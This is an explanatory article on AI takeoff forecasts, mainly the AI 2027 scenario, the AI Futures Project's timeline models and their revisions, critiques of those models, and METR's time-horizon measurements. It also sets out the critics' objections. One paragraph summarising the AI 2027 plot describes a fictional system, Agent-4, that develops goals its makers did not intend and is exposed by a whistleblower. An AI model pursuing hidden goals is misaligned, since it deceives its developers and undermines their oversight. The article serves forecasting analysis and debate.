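# Critiques of short-horizon AI takeoff forecasts: the speed of progress and the weight of domain limits

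## What do the short-horizon forecasts say, and what do their critics dispute?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some researchers expect this to take months, while others expect it to take decades or doubt that it will happen. The dispute became much more concrete in April 2025, when the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in December 2027. In November 2026, the group announced that it now expects the scenario's central event to happen in the year the scenario gave.

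Short-horizon forecasts predict that the automation of AI research, or superhuman AI, will arrive within about one to five years of the forecast. Most rest on the argument that once AI can do a good part of the work of improving AI systems, it will speed up the development of the next system, which can then do more of that work. If this loop produces accelerating progress through better software alone, with no growth in the stock of chips, forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion. Many critics accept that the loop exists but doubt that it is as strong as the forecasters believe, or that a breakthrough inside one company would reach everyone else quickly.

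### Three clocks

People who argue about AI "timelines" are often forecasting different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) lists six things the word might refer to, including the time until a system has a particular ability, until AI affects the physical world, and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Most of the dispute over takeoff concerns three such timelines.

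An AI takeoff forecast can be divided into three periods. The first lasts until AI can do AI research without human help. The second runs from then until AI beats top human experts at practically every intellectual task. The third ends when the world outside the AI companies has changed a great deal, for instance when most firms have rebuilt their work around the new systems, or when the economy grows faster than ever before. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) similarly separates claims about self-improvement, superintelligence and social transformation, and points out that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Someone can consistently believe that the first period will end in one year and the third in forty.

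Specialists define the start of takeoff differently. In a February 2026 research note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, uses "timelines" for the wait until AI can automate coding or research and "takeoff" for what follows. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts takeoff earlier, when AI has mastered coding but people still decide which experiments to run. Its "takeoff of about one year" therefore includes a period that falls under "timelines" in METR's usage.

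### The milestones

Forecasters mark off the clocks with a few named milestones, and define two of them by imagining a staffing decision.

The first is an automated coder. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This bar is lower than it may sound, because the company could still find its engineers useful as long as it found the AI more valuable.

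A superhuman AI researcher, or SAR, passes a similar test for research as a whole: a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide research into implementing experiments (writing the code, running it, watching it) and selecting them (having ideas, setting priorities, working out what a result means). Forecasters call skill at selection "research taste", and it accounts for most of the difference between an automated coder and a SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to master implementation first, because examples of code are plentiful and a computer can often check whether code works. Nobody has a quick way to check whether a research direction was a good choice.

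The third milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project also describes it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. This definition concerns capability rather than adoption, so a TED-AI could exist inside one company's data centres while nearly every office in the world carries on as before.

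The 2025 and 2026 forecasts for "SAR" are for similar but not identical events, because the definition has changed. In 2025, a SAR had to do the job of the best human researcher 30 times faster, in 30 times as many copies as the company had researchers. The 2026 definition depends only on which team the company would choose.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is still the best-known scenario of a short takeoff. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, decides to build AI systems that are good above all at AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland has a strong record in forecasting competitions. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

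The scenario uses a progress multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up the company's research. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company finds as many algorithmic improvements in one week with AI's help as it would in a week and a half without it.

| Date in the scenario | Leading system | What it can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems very fast, but does badly at even simple long tasks | 1.5 |
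| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Comes close to the top human experts at implementing experiments; has the research taste of a below-average company scientist | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than the best human, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after further training | Does most of the research; the best humans still add some taste and planning | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | about 50 |

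In the version of the story where nobody slows down, AI becomes vastly better than the best human researchers in November 2027 and much better than the best humans at every cognitive task in December.

AI 2027 forecasts a much smaller speedup in AI progress than the size of its AI workforce might suggest. In its scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, which together equal 50,000 of the world's best coders working at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times faster, because experiments still need time on the company's chips and extra coding has diminishing returns. By June, algorithmic progress is 10 times faster, but overall AI progress is only about five times faster. This is because AI 2027 attributes about half of ordinary AI progress to growth in computing power, which continues at its usual rate. The forecast therefore accounts for bottlenecks,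 and critics who say it ignores them are mistaken. The disagreement is about how much the bottlenecks slow progress.

The forecast depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that human researchers, without AI help and with a fixed supply of chips, would need about 4 years to get from a superhuman coder to a SAR, 19 more to reach an AI vastly better than the best researchers, and another 95 to reach full superintelligence. They expected AI to shorten all of that to roughly a year, but they were very uncertain. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, their 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

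The rest of the plot is largely political. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-4 turns out to have goals that its makers did not intend, and a whistleblower leaks the evidence in October. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company and the government race on and one in which they slow down. The wider world changes later than the laboratory does. The job market for junior programmers is in turmoil by late 2026, and the public gets a cheap version of Agent-3 in July 2027, when the company already has far more capable systems in training.

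Many readers took the title as a prediction that all this would probably happen in 2027. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought the events as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, for example, was 2030.

### The forecasts of November 2026

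Over the next year and a half, the group's dates moved later and then earlier again. In December 2025, *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) introduced a new version of the group's forecasting model, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported separate medians for the three forecasters who kept the model up to date. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a one-in-ten chance that an automated coder would come after October 2070.

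Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a SAR will likely arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance of TED-AI before the end of 2027 at 35 to 65%. They based the new figures on several simple extrapolations and a larger simulation. The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which they inferred that AI was already speeding up one leading company's progress by a factor of about 1.7.

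These figures are based on the assumption that companies and governments do not deliberately slow down, although the authors urge them to slow down in the same post. If a SAR arrives at some point during 2027 and TED-AI has roughly even odds of existing by December, the authors must also think that a few months could be enough to get from one to the other.

Other forecasters interpret the same news similarly, but with different degrees of confidence. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic assessment, published *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) the day after the assessment came out. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a "naive" extrapolation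 gives superintelligence within a year.

### How forecasters measure progress

Two measures come up throughout this debate.

The time horizon expresses an AI system's ability as a length of human working time. METR collects software tasks, pays skilled people to do them and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve, *p*(*t*), that estimates the model's chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time *t*. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p*(*t*) = 0.5, and the 80% time horizon is the value at which *p*(*t*) = 0.8. Because *p*(*t*) falls as *t* grows, the 80% time horizon is always shorter than the 50% time horizon. For example, a model that succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and half of three-hour tasks has an 80% time horizon of half an hour and a 50% time horizon of three hours.

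METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure refers to how long the tasks take a human; AI agents usually finish them several times faster. GPT-5's chance of success varies widely among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is a capable newcomer to the project, and an employee who knows the code well would often need less time.

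Forecasters care most about the growth rate. The 50% time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since updated the measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the new version adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer.

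The second measure, the research group Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score. This puts models from different years on the same scale, which no single test can do for long. Suppose an older model scores 95% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, while a newer model scores 96% and 60%. Judged by the easy test alone, progress would seem to have stopped, but an index that includes both tests shows a clear gain.

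A point on such a scale has no everyday meaning, so forecasters mostly watch how many points the best models gain in a year. AI companies keep internal versions of the index, and METR's assessment took its headline number from Anthropic's version. The best score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The second rate is a little over 1.9 times the first, which is the basis for the claim that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed.

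### What the critics dispute

Critics raise five main objections, which apply to different clocks.

Some critics think the forecasting models are too weak to support a date. METR found in a February note that changing one uncertain setting in the AI Futures Project's model, which governs whether the growth of time horizons itself speeds up, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This is a reason to trust the stated dates less, mainly on the first clock, but the true dates could be earlier or later than forecast.

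Another group of critics points out that AI has gained most where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and that much of research and professional work can't be checked this way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If this pattern continues, it lengthens the last part of the first clock, where AI has to acquire research taste, and most of the second, where it has to master every other field.

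The third objection is that computing power limits AI research. An AI company can copy its AI researchers at will, but every experiment they design needs time on chips, and chips take years to plan and manufacture. This objection applies mainly to the second clock, because that is when AI labour becomes abundant and experiments become the scarce input.

Slow deployment concerns only the third clock. Firms, regulators and the public need time to adopt even an excellent technology. This point is central to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that AI is a "normal technology".

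Finally, critics cite the poor record of past predictions of rapid technological change. In principle this criticism applies to all three clocks, since forecasters have misjudged both what inventors would achieve and how soon people would use it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked part of their own record and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

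Most of these objections leave room for AI to automate coding soon. The objection about narrow domains even gives a reason to expect it, because coding is among the easiest kinds of work for a computer to check. The objection about computing power matters most once coding labour is already cheap, and the one about deployment concerns what happens after the technology is invented. A critic's forecast can also be close to the one being criticised. METR's note rejects the AI Futures Project's heavy reliance on time horizons, but its own simpler model still predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

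Williams, who broadly sympathises with the sceptics, makes the same observation about their side as a whole. In his view, their best arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and social change more gradual than the forecasters expect, not that AI is heading for a different outcome. The AI Futures Project published a post in November 2025 on its common ground with the "normal technology" camp. The arrival of an automated coder in 2027 or 2028 would therefore do little to settle the dispute, since both sides could say they had expected it. They disagree about what would happen in the months and years after that.

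## Are the forecasting models sound?

The timelines in *AI 2027* came with a computer model of about 300 lines of code, which covers only the part of the first clock that ends when AI can take over coding. *AI 2027* used the model to argue that 2027 was a plausible year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Lifland similarly said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be.

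In June 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, compared the model's code with the AI 2027 team's explanation of it and argued that the model's basic structure was unsound. The team has since rebuilt the model, and the team's forecasts have moved by years in both directions.

### How the original model worked

The model's target was a superhuman coder. This is an AI that gives a company the output it would get if all its coders were as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster and came in 30 copies each. Lifland and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic each entered their own estimates. The simpler of their two methods, time horizon extension, has six steps:

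1. Start with the 80% time horizon of early 2025, about 15 minutes, and a doubling time of 4.5 months.
2. Choose the time horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years, to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks, and Jurkovic chose a month and a half.
3. Extrapolate until the curve reaches that level. Each forecaster gave about 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. They gave about the same to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.
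4. Add a few months for the company to make the AI cheap enough.
5. Shorten the total to allow for the help that AI gives researchers along the way, which grows as AI improves.
6. Repeat many times, drawing the inputs at random from the forecaster's range of estimates, and read off the spread of dates.

The forecasters preferred a more elaborate method, "benchmarks and gaps". It first estimates when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. From that date it extrapolates the time horizon as before, but only until AI can reliably complete well-specified coding projects that take a person about half a month. The forecasters then guess how long AI will need to close each remaining gap between those projects and real software work, such as the difference in the size and complexity of the code. When titotal added up the point estimates, the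 extrapolation took about 18 months and closing the gaps took about 24 more.

FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed to the AI 2027 project, disagreed with its results in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025). Like the AI Futures team, the group thought superhuman coders could well arrive soon, but it gave this a lower probability.

### Why the time horizon becomes infinite

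Most of the trouble is in step 3. Suppose the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before. An endless series of doublings then takes

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + 0.729*T* + … = *T* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*T*.

With *T* = 4.5 months, the total is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, however short it was at the start. As a formula, the time horizon *H* after *t* months is

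*H* = *H*₀ × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58),

where *H*₀ is the starting value. As *t* approaches 45, the expression in brackets approaches zero and *H* grows without limit, whatever *H*₀ is. Beyond that point the formula produces nonsense. When titotal used it to calculate the time horizon for 2030, the answer was a complex number with a negative real part.

The table shows how many months each curve needs, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours and leaving out the allowance for AI's help.

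| Starting time horizon | Target | Exponential curve | Superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | just under 45 months |

Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes delays the superhuman coder by more than 13 years on the exponential curve, but by only eight months on the superexponential one. When a Reddit user made this change in the project's code, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because the runs without superexponential growth took much longer.

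An infinite value at some future date doesn't by itself make the curve useless. The simulation stops at the chosen threshold, and titotal accepts that the curve could be defended as a short-term approximation. The more serious problem is that the predicted date depends almost entirely on two inputs, the first doubling time and the 10% reduction. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, the ten-year target would take 51 months instead of 37, a bigger change than dividing the starting value by 60 billion would produce. Yet the model used a fixed 10%, with no range around it and no explanation for the choice.

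### How good was the evidence for the curve?

AI 2027 gave several reasons to expect superexponential growth. One was that longer tasks may demand fewer new skills, so going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this, especially for language models, because examples and tutorials for short tasks are plentiful while a year-long project takes experience. AI 2027 also cited the recent speedup in METR's data, but the speedup rested on a few data points and could have come from a one-off gain from a new training method.

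Another of their arguments supported the opposite conclusion. They noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training than they used to. But if older models were released seven months after training and newer ones after one month, progress measured by release dates looks faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

METR's data, only 11 points, could not settle the matter. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters and each growing faster than exponentially. The curves fit about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six plausible stories, none of which titotal endorsed, gave a similar spread. METR's long-run trend reached Lifland's ten-year threshold in 2035, the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 reached it in mid-2029, and a curve that levelled off never reached it.

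The allowance for AI's help in step 5 had a different problem. Applied to past years, the formula implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%. The assumed speedup made even the "exponential" version of the model grow faster than exponentially.

The published explanation also differed from the code. It described fitting an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores to find when AI would match the best humans, but the code instead used dates entered by each forecaster. Lifland said the fit had informed his estimate and promised to make this clear. titotal first called the omission a falsehood but withdrew the word after finding the entered dates in a table.

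Even the project's best-known graph, a steeply rising curve of time horizons, did not come from the model. Lifland said it was there to give a rough sense of the forecast, and later agreed that it was not representative. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. This was evidence against the graph, which showed four hours by the end of the year, but little evidence about the model. The model's exponential and superexponential curves start from 15 minutes in April and both pass through about 28 minutes in August, because the two kinds of growth look almost the same over a single doubling. A commenter nevertheless took the result as strong evidence against the superexponential model, because of the graph's four-hour figure.

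### What the authors changed and what they defended

Lifland read the critique before publication and accepted several points. He was already working on a new version of the model, which the group put on its website in June 2025. This version included a range of values for the 10% reduction and pushed his superhuman coder dates about two years later. It also assigned roughly a 90% chance to growth becoming superexponential at some point, often after a delay. Titotal thought this assumption was no better justified than the original.

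The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defends its approach on the grounds that a flawed explicit model is better than none. It says that only some of the inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses, but that people who forecast without a model make the same kind of guesses in their heads, where nobody can inspect them. Kokotajlo says he doesn't trust the model much, but that there is no other single method he trusts more. Lifland's model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but from the start he put his own median at 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

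titotal has no quarrel with rough models as an intellectual exercise. The objection is to presenting them as rigorous research and to people basing life decisions on them, and titotal recommends plans that would hold up under very different futures. The authors' defence is a good reason to build the model and publish the code, since an outsider could find these errors only because the code was public. It does less to justify the confidence that many readers took from the graphs.

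### The model that replaced it

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 covers both the first and second clocks. It measures progress in effective compute, the training compute a company would need to match a given model using today's methods. Effective compute grows when the company buys more chips or when its software becomes more efficient.

The time horizon now has one job, which is to set how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The rest of the model describes how research produces better software. Coding labour and experimental compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. Multiplying that by research taste gives the total research effort, *R*. Software efficiency, *S*, then grows according to

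d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − β) × *R*,

where β measures how much harder new improvements become to find as the software gets better.

With Lifland's estimates, this model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the January 2027 date from the superexponential version of the old model. By its developers' accounting, roughly two of those years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research and had a bug in how it filled in AI's contribution between the present and the superhuman coder. This was the step that titotal had checked by running it backwards. Three other changes added about a year each: expecting slower growth in chips and staff, counting experimental compute as an input, and revising the other estimates.

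The forecast still uses the superexponential curve, and this choice still makes a large difference. Kokotajlo found that a purely exponential trend would move his automated coder date from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he also assumed the faster doubling of recent years. His argument for keeping the curve is better than the ones the group gave in 2025. Suppose a model's time horizon is the length of task beyond which you'd be better off hiring a human. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length then has an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such an AI is possible, the trend must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This doesn't show that the change has begun or that it is gradual, and Kokotajlo accepts that a sudden jump would also fit.

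A fast takeoff is also less likely in the new model. In the original takeoff model, each doubling of AI's speedup of research took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one, which leads to runaway growth. In the new model, with Lifland's median estimates and only research taste improving, each doubling would take about 1.2 times as long as the last. He was very unsure of this, and the doublings still sped up in 38% of his simulations.

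### Replacing time horizons with uplift and revenue

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were openly dissatisfied with time horizons. They wrote that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite value would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate how capable an automated coder must be.

The method the forecasters trust most uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In its simplest form, the method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

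The weak point is the current value of the uplift, because measurements of it disagree. METR's study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff survey gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives an automated coder in the spring of 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives one in the autumn of 2027. That range is wide, but the forecast at least changes with the measurement, which it hardly did under the old superexponential curve.

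The second addition uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first builds an automated coder, and extrapolate the trend to that level. Kokotajlo got similar dates from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods and each method needs at least one number that nobody can measure yet. The authors acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland, however, saw the results of the simple uplift method before settling on his inputs.

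### From METR's estimate to 2027

The November 2026 forecast starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's internal capability score had begun rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the extra speed. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI's help alone would give a rate about 1.7 times the old one.

That figure is quite uncertain. 凤凰网 reports that METR's 95% interval for the 1.9 was 1.5 to 2.8, and that different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI's share stays at 80%, which is itself a guess, the AI-driven pace would be between 1.4 and 2.4 using the 95% interval, and between 1.1 and 2.5 using the wider range.

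Taken at face value, the speedup of 1.7 was much higher than the forecasters had expected. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated futures in which it did. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because faster early progress implies that the speedup has grown less steeply since.

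Filtering like this is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is right and some of its inputs were wrong. It is much less reliable if the model itself is wrong, because the few simulations that match the new figure may do so for the wrong reasons. The forecasters tried to find out why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

They therefore also tried several simpler methods. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027 for a SAR. The trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and staff members' own reports of uplift gave mid-2028. These dates are close together and don't depend on the full simulation, but they all assume that trends at one or two companies will continue for another year or more.

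The step from a SAR to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is more open to doubt. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the model treats TED-AI as one more milestone in AI research, so any evidence of faster AI research also brings forward the forecast date for TED-AI. People with long timelines usually reject that link. METR's finding can't settle the disagreement, because METR looked only at progress in AI research. The modelers had described their conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

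### What the revisions show

Press reports of these forecasts often confuse one milestone with another. For example, 凤凰网 reported in the summary line of its article that the SAR forecast had moved forward by five months. In the group's own post, five months is how far AI's speedup of research had run ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The medians below come from the group's posts and are the authors' overall judgements, not raw model results.

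| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | 2030 | mid-2032 | – |
| December 2025 | SAR | 2031 | – | – |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
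| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | – | – |

A superhuman coder has to be faster and cheaper than an automated coder, so the first two rows understate how much later the forecasts became in 2025. In August 2026 the authors also agreed to base their dates on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some had already been assuming this, while others had said they were allowing for slowdowns.

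The forecast moved much later in 2025, which is the best evidence that the method is fragile. The forecasters say that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did. Correcting mistakes in their own work was enough to move the forecast by several years.

The revision of April 2026 looks more like a response to evidence. In December, Kokotajlo thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two. New models instead kept to the fast trend, so Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimates of the doubling time. But Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That change was a judgement, and another forecaster could have seen the same model and kept the estimate at three years.

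Part of this movement was also predictable. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected his next update to go in that direction. A forecaster who knows which way the next revision will go has good reason to make some of it immediately. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the reaction to METR's report in November. He thinks many who suddenly changed their timelines should have done so months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their progress.

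Large changes in a median are less alarming when the forecaster was very uncertain to begin with. Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder in December 2025 ran from mid-2027 to 2085, so moving his median from 2032 to 2030 was a small step within it. The November surprise is harder to excuse. The forecast was for less than three months ahead, and if METR is right, even the boldest author had given the true figure less than a 4% chance. titotal had correctly warned that the model's ranges were too narrow, but progress was faster than the model allowed, while most critics had been concerned about an error in the other direction.

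Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree with each other. In August 2026, their median forecasts for the automated coder were still more than two years apart, even though they used the same code and published evidence. When a reader pointed out that their views were not converging, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The gap comes from inputs that each estimates by judgement, above all how much AI is already helping and how quickly that help is growing. Kokotajlo had written the previous December that he would much rather extrapolate from good studies of coding uplift, repeated every six months, than from time horizons, if only such studies existed.

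## Does success on test tasks carry over to real research work?

Many forecasts of automated AI research start from how well AI models do on tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that the AI Futures Project has called METR's time horizon test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Anyone who extrapolates from it must assume that a model that succeeds on METR's tasks would also succeed at the work of an AI company.

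In November 2026, figures from OpenAI and Google made it possible to check this assumption by showing how often AI agents finish the work that the companies' own researchers give them. The results look much worse than the test scores. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the benchmarks overstate the length of task AI can handle by a factor of more than 30, though much of that factor may come from measuring human time in two different ways.

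### How METR builds its tests

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test's 170 tasks in three groups. The 66 shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and include fixing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and writing a script that converts data between formats (56 minutes). The remaining seven are machine-learning research projects of eight hours each.

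METR timed more than 800 attempts at the tasks by skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose length METR's researchers estimated. Each AI model then tries each task about eight times, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded.

METR fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance that a model completes a task of length *t* is

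*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% time horizon of *h* × 4^(−1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones. A β of about 0.86 gives a factor of five.

The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than their level. If the test contains tasks that are easy for AI, every model's time horizon comes out too high, but the trend from one model to the next barely changes. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

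Equal steps on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on a later version of the test with 228 tasks. They found that for tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, the time taken barely predicts how difficult a task is for AI. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

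### Why test tasks are tidier than real work

Before a program can score a task, someone has to decide exactly what counts as success, write it into the instructions and give the solver everything needed to achieve it. A researcher with a vague idea for an experiment still has to do all of this, which is often the hard part.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether tidiness matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes while the solver is working. Among tasks of the same length, AI did worse on the messier ones, but it improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy tasks. This is evidence against critics who think progress is confined to tidy problems, though it is limited because even the messiest tasks had a program to score them.

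Automatic tests can also pass work that a colleague would reject. SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, takes real problems from open-source software and runs automatic tests on the AI's solutions. According to the title of a METR note linked in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many solutions that pass those tests would not be merged into the project's main code.

Training probably widens the gap between performance on test tasks and performance in real research work. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success, so companies need a quick way to recognise success. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that this works best on automatically scored tasks like METR's. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speedup in several measures of AI progress around the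 release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. The available benchmarks mostly covered programming and mathematics.

### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR's test was barely hard enough to measure the best models. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives two reasons for the wide interval besides the lack of hard tasks: the test has few very long tasks, and the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses than the times for shorter ones. Trend lines such as the one in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) leave out models above METR's 16-hour limit, and so exclude the best ones.

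METR published a new version of the test on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment and colleagues whose title says that AI capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task the best models can complete was still doubling about every 3.6 months.

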